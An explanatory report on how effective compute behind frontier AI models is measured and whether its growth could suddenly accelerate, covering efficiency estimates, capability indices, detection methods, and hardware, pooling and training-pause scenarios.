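# Could frontier AI progress suddenly speed up? Short-run acceleration in effective compute growth

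## What is effective compute, and what would count as a sudden acceleration?

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence by combining the amount of computation developers use to train a model with the efficiency of their methods. Researchers apply it mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series. By most estimates, the effective compute behind these models has grown at least tenfold a year since the early 2010s. A sudden acceleration would be a period of months or a few years in which it grew much faster than that, for example because of a surge in hardware, a new training method, or AI systems that do AI research themselves. Judging whether one has happened, or how likely one is, requires a trend to compare against and a threshold for how far above that trend growth must be.

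Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the training compute needed to reach a given capability with the methods of a chosen base year, divided by the compute needed with current methods. If developers needed nine units of compute to reach a capability in 2022 and one unit in 2024, algorithmic efficiency rose ninefold. A single improvement of this kind is called a compute multiplier, so a technique that halves the compute needed is a 2x multiplier.

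### Two curves and the gap between them

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains the idea with a chart that plots capability on the vertical axis against training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Running one training method with different amounts of compute produces a rising line. Improving the method, for example by filtering the training data better, shifts the whole line to the left because reaching each level of capability now requires less compute. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute efficiency gain.

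The same gap has a vertical reading. A developer who keeps the old budget and adopts the new method ends up higher on the capability axis. To get that high with the old method, the developer would have had to multiply the budget by the efficiency gain. Hence the definition:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a later model that uses twice the compute and has algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance. Effective compute has then increased fourfold. Because teams adjust old methods before running them at a much larger scale, METR asks how much more compute a team would have needed to get the same performance with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them.

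The chart simplifies reality in at least two ways. First, it assumes that the two lines are parallel, so that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's summary, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a budget of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the lines to 10^23 operations puts the advantage above 20,000x, but that number deserves little trust because it is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. Still, if the lines do diverge, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas actually comes from a few old ones that yield larger gains as budgets grow.

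The other problem is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, which looks like an enormous efficiency gain on the chart. But it does little to advance the frontier, because it gives developers no way to surpass the teacher.

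### How fast each factor grows

Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so the yearly growth factors of the two multiply and their logarithms add. If compute and efficiency each grow 10x in a year, effective compute grows 100x, or two orders of magnitude. In this subject, the "rate" of growth means the logarithmic rate, which is the slope of the line on a log chart. Doubling the rate of something that grows 3x a year therefore makes it grow 9x a year, not 6x.

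Training compute is the better measured of the two factors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that compute for notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5x a year since 2010, based on estimates that Epoch AI compiled. Companies publish little about their largest runs, and the 90% interval for 2022 to 2024 alone is 1.5x to 11.8x. The long-run figure may also overstate recent growth, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

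The usual historical figure for algorithmic efficiency is 3x a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used over 200 evaluations of language models on two standard bodies of text from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is equivalent to 2.8x a year. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that produce, among other things, models that reason at length before they answer. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and a figure of about 3x from a study of open models' prices.

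Newer estimates run higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model and then fitted a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases for a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but use the same methods. The estimate used three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6.

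Nearly all the uncertainty in that 6x comes from k. Two of the LLaMA generations imply 4x and 5x a year, the third implies 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the 20x figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, the speed at which followers can reproduce what someone has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach each level of capability fell. The median across capability levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. These figures include all gains from distillation. They matter for questions about who can build models of a given capability, but they probably overstate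 how far better methods advance the frontier.

It is also noisy, since few models fall on each line. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a 5^12-fold reduction in required compute per year, or about 240 million-fold.

The published range is wide. Epoch AI's essay estimates a rate of around 10x a year with all training included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and adds that the guess might change from day to day. It also acknowledges that the number is a little hard to believe, since at that rate GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ a millionfold in efficiency, though their designs are not so very different. The essay attributes much of the gain to better training data, and some to the widening gap between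 the lines at larger scale. "Algorithmic" efficiency is therefore a loose name for a category that includes improvements in data.

### A baseline of 15x a year

If training compute grows 5x a year (rounded up) and algorithmic efficiency improves at its historical rate of 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and doubles about every three months. Some estimates are higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a further 3x for post-training, an informal estimate by Anthropic, and gets more than 30x a year. It also estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which was released about four years earlier. Growth of 15x a year would give about 50,000x over four years, so the 15x baseline is somewhat cautious.

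If software progress doubled its rate, from 3x to 9x a year, while hardware kept growing 5x a year, effective compute would grow 5 × 9 = 45x a year. Although the annual multiplier would triple from 15x to 45x, growth would be only 1.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale (log 45 / log 15 ≈ 1.4). Progress that used to take a year would take about eight and a half months.

For the overall growth rate to double, effective compute would have to grow 15 × 15 = 225x a year. If training compute still grows 5x a year, software efficiency would have to grow 45x a year instead of 3x, which is about 3.5 times the baseline rate of software progress (log 45 / log 3). Software progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two because training compute, which supplies most of the baseline growth, does not speed up.

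That share depends on the software estimate. The table repeats the calculation for estimates of 6x and 10x, with training compute growing 5x a year in every row.

| Algorithmic efficiency now | Effective compute now | Effective compute if the software rate doubles | Overall rate compared with before | Software speed-up needed to double the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 15x a year | 45x a year | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
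| 6x a year | 30x a year | 180x a year | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 10x a year | 50x a year | 500x a year | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

The assumed rate of software progress changes the answers less than one might expect. Even if software efficiency already improves 10x a year, software progress would have to speed up well over twofold to double the growth rate of effective compute.

Growth before and after a suspected acceleration has to be measured with the same method. On the 15x baseline, a doubling requires software progress of 45x a year, and MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress today is already 16x to 60x. Comparing the trend from one method with the latest estimate from another could therefore show an acceleration that never happened.

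### Three shapes on a log chart

Steady growth in effective compute of 15x a year appears as a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against time. Effective compute can rise above that line in different ways.

One kind of acceleration is a one-off step. Suppose a new method worth 10x arrives within a single year, and growth then returns to its previous rate. Effective compute rises 150x that year and 15x in each year after it, staying about ten months of ordinary progress ahead of the old trend. A step is easy to mistake for a lasting acceleration, because the growth rate measured over that one year is 1.85 times the baseline. Measured over two years, it is 1.4 times. Steps like this may account for a good deal of past progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains, in logarithmic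 terms, at 2023 levels of compute. Small refinements fill the long stretches between such jumps, so the 3x-a-year trend would partly be an average of the two.

Another possibility is a temporary period of faster growth. If software progress ran at 9x a year for two years and then dropped back to 3x, the line would return to its old slope but stay 9x above the old trend. On a chart drawn years later, this would be hard to tell from a 9x step. The difference matters a great deal while the faster growth is under way, because nobody can yet see it slowing.

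The last kind is a faster rate that either persists or keeps rising. If it persists, the line is straight again but steeper. If it keeps rising, the line curves upwards and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model of how AI might automate its own research, produces both this kind and the fading kind, depending on its settings. In its fastest runs, successive doublings of capability keep getting quicker. In others, the feedback fades and further progress requires more compute.

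None of these shapes depends on how capable AI can eventually become. Suppose, for illustration, that returns run out once effective compute is a trillion times (10^12) what it is today. At 15x a year, that ceiling is about ten years off. A single year at 225x would use up 2.4 of the twelve orders of magnitude instead of 1.2 and bring the ceiling about a year closer, but it would still be a sudden acceleration. Even the explosive runs of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* level off as they approach the model's limits of intelligence. A distant ceiling limits how far growth can eventually go, but it has almost no bearing on how fast effective compute grows over the next two years. Nor is plenty of headroom evidence that a burst is coming.

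### The thresholds in use

Two definitions put a number on "much faster". METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, built one for a 2025 survey. METR defines this acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That is three times the earlier exponential growth rate. With a baseline of 15x a year, it means growth of about 3,400x a year, or about 11 million x over the two years. The surveyed forecasters thought this was plausible but unlikely. No benchmark spans so wide a gap, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' relative economic value.

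Anthropic sets a lower bar but attaches more conditions to it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, treats AI research as dramatically accelerated when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each normally contribute 3x a year, or 9x in all, so an accelerated year would bring 81x. If compute stayed at 3x, algorithms would have to supply 27x, which is three years of progress at their former rate. In an April 2026 note, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold is a doubling of progress in aggregate capabilities, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

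METR's and Anthropic's definitions treat a one-off gain differently. Under METR's, a large enough gain counts, but on the 15x baseline it would have to be worth about 50,000x within the two-year window. A one-off gain of 15x would double a single year's growth but would not by itself meet Anthropic's test. Anthropic compares the new rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend, if continued, seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

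Since July 2026 the policy has also excluded cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow down enough to cancel the effect. Overall progress has to speed up, or Anthropic has to expect that it will. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

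## How would a sudden acceleration show up in the data?

Nobody can measure effective compute directly, because no developer would pay to train a model with the base year's methods until it matched a new one, just to measure the compute required. Analysts infer it either by estimating compute and efficiency separately or by working back from models' test scores. A sudden acceleration could appear in one of these measures months before the others, or in only one of them.

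### Compute times efficiency

The most literal way to measure effective compute is to estimate training compute and efficiency separately and multiply them. Analysts estimate training compute from what developers disclose about their chips, the length of a run, or the size of the model and its data. They then attribute to efficiency any rise in capability that the added compute cannot explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra capital and labour cannot explain, which economists attribute to productivity.

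Because efficiency is estimated as a residual, it includes every error in the estimates behind it. If a company used twice as much compute as analysts think, the analysts' efficiency figure will be double the true value, and a surge in hardware will look like a surge in software. Public data is scarcest for post-training, where Epoch AI finds too little to work out a growth trend. One older statistical estimate also assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result badly, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower.

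Analysts often use a historical rate for software efficiency growth, such as 3x a year, instead of measuring it again. This method can reveal a surge in hardware but not in software, because it assumes that software is on trend. Estimating efficiency from recent models is not much better over short periods. Ho and colleagues grouped models of similar capability and tracked how quickly the compute needed to reach that capability fell. Their estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year depending on the group, which is too wide a range to detect a doubling of the rate.

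### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) requires no estimate of compute at all. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score per model. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

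Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 capability points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

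The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so only differences and slopes are meaningful. Existing scores also change when new results come in. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in data Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026. Comparing growth before and after a date therefore requires scores from a single edition of the index.

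Getting from ECI points to effective compute requires a link from outside the index. The relation from the previous section, capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, provides one. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, which corresponds to 20 ECI points. With their average k of 0.168, this gives a rough conversion:

ECI points gained ≈ 4 × ln(growth in effective compute)

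With the average k, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points, so recent ECI growth of 14 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing 33x a year. This conversion is as uncertain as k itself. Using the k from each of the three LLaMA generations separately gives growth rates from 19x to about 130x a year.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses capability as a length of time. METR gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take, then runs each model on the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. It also reports the length for 80%. Horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts look at their doubling time.

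Like the ECI, the horizon contains no information about training compute, but it closely tracks the broader capability score. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, so the scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in horizons. The median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb from the ECI's launch, when a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

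The table uses the two fitted relations to sketch how the same growth would look in each measure. All rows use the average k.

| Effective compute | ECI | Time horizon doubles about every |
|---|---|---|
| 15x a year | 11 points a year | 5 months |
| 33x a year | 14 points a year | 4 months |
| 225x a year | 22 points a year | 2.5 months |
| 1,100x a year | 28 points a year | 2 months |

Recent ECI growth therefore implies a faster rate than the 15x baseline, but the two figures come from different methods, and uncertainty in k could account for most of the difference.

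### Testing for a bend

The simplest test for an acceleration compares a straight line with a line that has one bend. The bent line has more parameters, so it always fits past data at least as well. Analysts therefore penalise the extra parameters or check whether the bent line predicts data they held back.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to each of four measures. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper fits each curve to only the early models and tests how well it predicts later ones, mainly over the next six months. It then adds another observation and repeats the process. It also uses data interpolated daily between record scores, because more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress.

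On three of the four measures, the best prediction came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. So the test could show that growth had sped up, but not whether the faster rate was steady or still rising.

Dating a bend is difficult too. Epoch AI dates the 2024 break in trend to April on the ECI and October on METR's horizon, while *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of the faster trend in February or March. These estimates differ by several months even in hindsight, which suggests that anyone could say little about a bend that began last month.

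Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration to test how soon it could be detected. In their example, 600 simulated models appear over ten years, and each takes a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. Capability rises linearly until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. They fed only the resulting scores into their method, fitted a line with one bend at an unknown date, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was sufficiently steeper than the slope before it.

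With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

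This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If an analyst starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that growth has doubled, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the test never missed a real doubling. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations, which people should then investigate by other means.

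Detecting an acceleration in real data would probably take longer than the simulation suggests. The simulated example has five new models a month, all scattered around the same line. On the ECI, only 13 reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, roughly one every seven weeks. When the researchers ran their procedure on real scores, the slope after the 2024 break was 1.95 times the slope before it, just short of their 2x threshold.

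### If ECI growth doubled from 14 to 28 points

According to Epoch AI, the record ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If growth doubled to 28 points a year, the record would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points above it after six.

The uncertainty in a single score is almost as large as the three-month gap. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that set the record in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points in either direction. Models also scatter around the trend for ordinary reasons, such as one developer releasing just before a rival.

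Epoch AI combines both kinds of uncertainty in a band that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. If the growth rate had doubled on 9 June 2026, when the fitted data end, a model exactly on the faster trend would have been 3.6 points above the old trend three months later. The upper edge of the band was then 5.6 points above the old trend, so the model would still have been inside the band. The faster trend would not have crossed the upper edge until mid-November, a little more than five months after the change. Even without an acceleration, about one new record in twenty should land above the band.

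Growth rates calculated from only two record-setting models can be misleading, as the spring of 2026 shows. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the record rose by 3.2 points in seven weeks, a pace of more than 23 points a year. Claude Fable 5 raised it by another 0.8 points almost seven weeks later, a pace of 6 points a year. The first interval alone would have suggested an acceleration and the second a slowdown, but growth over the whole period was about 15 points a year, almost exactly on trend.

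### When more compute looks like better software

The cause of an acceleration is hard to identify if some methods, like transformers, save more compute at larger scale, because extra hardware then raises measured efficiency even without new methods.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version as a formula:

effective compute = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, which helps only up to the scale of the available compute. Once A is larger than T, effective compute equals T². If training compute grows 5x a year, effective compute grows 25x. An analyst who divides effective compute growth by training compute growth will attribute 5x a year to software, even if the algorithms have not improved. If a surge in chips then doubles the exponential growth rate of training compute, from 5x to 25x a year, measured software progress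 also jumps to 25x. Effective compute would really accelerate, but entirely because of hardware.

The main evidence for such effects comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose experiments used small models of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The researchers undid a set of post-2017 refinements in a modern transformer, which made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size they tried. Those refinements therefore behave like the parallel shift on Epoch AI's chart, unlike the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

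The researchers combined these results with published estimates, extrapolated them to 2023 compute budgets, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012. About 88% of this gain, in logarithmic terms, came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the switch to transformers and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which replaced an earlier rule that gave too little to data. Refinements that help equally at every scale contributed only 2.6x.

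This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the method chosen for comparison. For example, a developer might use more compute each year to train the same mixture-of-experts transformer, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

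The study did not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. It also cannot rule out that better-tuned LSTMs would have kept up for longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected more compute, in which case they might have found different ones if compute had been fixed. Still, the results are a good reason not to attribute a jump in measured efficiency to software until someone has run the old and new methods side by side at more than one scale.

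### Higher scores without better training

Effective compute covers only training, but developers can also raise scores by using more computation when a model answers a question. OpenAI's Pro models, for example, work longer on each answer. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, scored 161.7. The 3-point difference equals about two and a half months of growth at the current trend, although the intervals for the two scores overlap. Pro models have set many of the recent records, so part of the frontier's growth may reflect higher spending per answer. Epoch AI notes that run-time computation increased in the same few months that reasoning models appeared, which makes it hard to separate the two causes of the 2024 break.

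Training compute and the ECI can move in opposite directions. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, yet GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher on the ECI. That is a pace of 28 points a year, twice the current trend. Taken at face value, the scores imply that effective compute grew 22-fold within five months, entirely because of software.

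Much of that comes from starting at GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training. It scored 5 points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Measured from o1 to GPT-5, the record score rose about 11.5 points a year, somewhat below trend. The rise from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is weaker evidence that growth in effective compute doubled in 2025 than that developers had found a way to raise benchmark scores with less compute.

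Developers may also tune their models to the tests. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks that major labs report in their own publications with ten that they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or roughly 3 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so the result is not statistically significant. But 3 points is nearly as large as the gap that a doubled growth rate would open in three months. A constant amount of tuning would raise the whole trend line without making it steeper, so only an increase in tuning could look like an acceleration.

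Legitimate training can have a similar effect if it concentrates on what the tests measure. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's 2026 analysis lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and labs have focused their training. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This evidence is weak because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, but it suggests that the ECI could accelerate without faster progress on other kinds of work.

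### Accelerations that the data would miss

Benchmarks can also make progress look slower than it is. When a model answers nearly every question on a benchmark, further improvement no longer raises its score. The ECI adds harder benchmarks to avoid this, but their difficulty is hard to estimate while few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a large enough leap could leave too few usable benchmarks to measure it.

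METR's horizon already has this problem. To estimate where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks long enough for the model to fail. Its current set contains few of them, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The best models reached that range in the first half of 2026. A model with a true horizon of 40 hours might be hard to distinguish from one with a horizon of 20 hours, although on the conversion above they would differ about threefold in effective compute. Until METR adds longer tasks, the horizon is poorly suited to detecting an acceleration at the frontier.

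Public scores also depend on which models companies choose to release. If a developer keeps its strongest models for internal use, an acceleration will appear late in public data, and releasing several of those models at once could make gradual progress look sudden. For example, according to a summary by Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave a higher figure for the company's benchmark progress than Anthropic's system card did, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

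## Could a surge in hardware or spending cause it?

The most direct way to speed up effective compute growth is to train models with more hardware. On the 15x baseline, if only training compute sped up, it would have to grow 75x a year instead of 5x to double the overall growth rate. Training compute growth has accelerated sharply before, but not to that pace.

### The acceleration of the 2010s

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that transistor density doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months (95% interval: 4.3 to 9.0). Annual growth rose from about 1.5x to 4.3x, which made the logarithmic growth rate 3.7 times as high. Growth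 has stayed fast, at 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, explains how this happened. Before 2012, researchers rarely trained on GPUs, the graphics chips that now dominate AI. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. By 2017, faster connections between chips, specialised hardware and training methods that split work more easily had made much larger training runs possible. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers paying to use more chips in parallel, and less to better chips.

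OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 onwards. Sevilla and colleagues think this figure mixes two trends. Compute for most projects kept doubling every five or six months, while a few corporate projects, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, used 10 to 100 times as much. Between September 2015 and December 2017, compute for these very large projects doubled every 3.0 months, a 16-fold increase per year, though that estimate rests on only seven models. Growth then slowed, with compute for the largest models doubling about every nine months. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

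Sevilla and colleagues suggest several reasons for the slowdown, including a global chip shortage, the difficulty of coordinating large clusters and limited budgets. Companies may also have kept some of their largest models secret.

Even if training compute grew as fast as it did from 2015 to 2017, today's overall growth rate would not double. Training compute growing 16x a year, with software at 3x, gives 48x a year, which is 1.4 times the baseline rate. That pace would also be much harder to repeat now. In 2018, OpenAI believed the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. A company could then multiply its budget tenfold without anyone building a chip factory. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres alone is now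 approaching $1 trillion a year.

### A very large cluster

A new data centre can give one company far more computing power within weeks. Epoch AI measures this power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. In May 2026 the largest site was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100 equivalents. By early November the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million.

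This doubling was close to trend, even though it looks sudden. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and extending that trend to November gives about 1.3 million. The next record on Epoch's list of known projects is a Google site expected to reach 2 million in October 2027, followed about six weeks later by another site with 3.5 million. Growth over those six weeks alone would look very fast, but both sites would be below the trend line because the record would have barely moved for most of the preceding year.

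A run on the whole of Colossus 2 would not necessarily be above trend either. Two months at 30% utilisation would provide about 2 × 10^27 operations, a little over 100 times the estimate of GPT-4's training compute in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. At the trend rate of 5x a year, training compute would have grown about 350-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026. A longer run would narrow the gap. New clusters on this scale are part of what keeps training compute growing 5x a year.

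### Moving compute into one training run

A laboratory can also make a training run larger by shifting compute from other uses, without buying more. Final training runs use a small share of its compute, and the rest goes to experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. Most of its 2024 research and development compute went to experiments.

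If a laboratory raises its largest run from 10% of its compute to 50%, training compute rises 5x, which is a year of normal growth. If it does this within a quarter, while the trend adds another 1.5x, training compute grows 7.5x in three months. That is five times the trend rate for training compute and 3.4 times the baseline rate for effective compute. Using the rough conversion from the previous section, the reallocation alone would add about 6 points to the ECI, enough to stand out from the noise in a single score.

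The effect on the growth rate fades quickly. Over one year, effective compute would grow 75x instead of 15x, which is 1.6 times the baseline rate. Over two years, the rate would be only 1.3 times the baseline. The laboratory also could not repeat the move, because going from 50% to 100% would only double the run's compute and would leave none for customers or experiments. If it returned to 10% for its next flagship a year later, that run would be no larger than the previous one. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, may have been one such unusually large run.

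Taking compute from customers is expensive when compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing about 10x a year while supply grows 3x to 4x. Taking compute from experiments slows the search for better algorithms.

Laboratories may also need this reserve just to keep training compute growing 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that they would shift compute towards training to maintain that rate for another year or two as their total compute grew more slowly. If total compute grew 2.5x a year, for example, the share going to the largest run would have to double annually to sustain 5x growth. Going from 10% to 50% would then take a little over two years and produce no acceleration.

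### Pooling chips through a merger or government programme

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates were 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily, so either may have had the most. If those two had merged, the combined company would have had 1.9 times OpenAI's compute. A government programme that pooled the compute of all five would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI.

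A small surge in hardware has already happened. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone would have increased Anthropic's end-of-2025 compute by a quarter, equal to about seven weeks of growth at 5x a year.

The table compares these one-off gains with the gain needed to double effective compute growth for one year, on the 15x baseline. The pooling rows assume that the largest run's share of compute stays the same unless stated otherwise.

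| Change | Gain in the largest run | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rents Colossus 1 | 1.25x | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind pool their chips | 1.9x | 5 months |
| All five laboratories pool their chips | 3.5x | 9 months |
| One laboratory raises its run from 10% to 50% of its compute | 5x | 12 months |
| All five pool their chips and raise one run from 10% to 50% | 18x | 21 months |
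| Needed to double effective compute growth for one year | 15x | 20 months |

Only the combination of pooling and reallocation passes the threshold. It would require five rivals to give half of their joint compute to a single model, and their hardware would be hard to combine. Anthropic alone uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Even an 18x gain is far smaller than the one-off gain of about 50,000x that would meet METR's two-year definition.

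### Training runs postponed by a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

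One worry is that a pause in training leads to a larger jump afterwards. Chips keep arriving during the pause, and researchers may keep finding better methods. When training resumes, the laboratory can skip the intermediate models and use all the new chips and methods at once. Suppose it normally trains a flagship model every six months, each with 2.2 times the compute of the one before. If it skips one, the next will have about five times the compute of its predecessor, and society will have to adapt to a year's growth in one step.

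But this jump only returns training compute to its old trend. Although a laboratory can accumulate chips during a pause, it cannot save their unused hours for later. To exceed the trend, it would have to train the next model for longer or on a larger share of its chips, and it could have done either without pausing.

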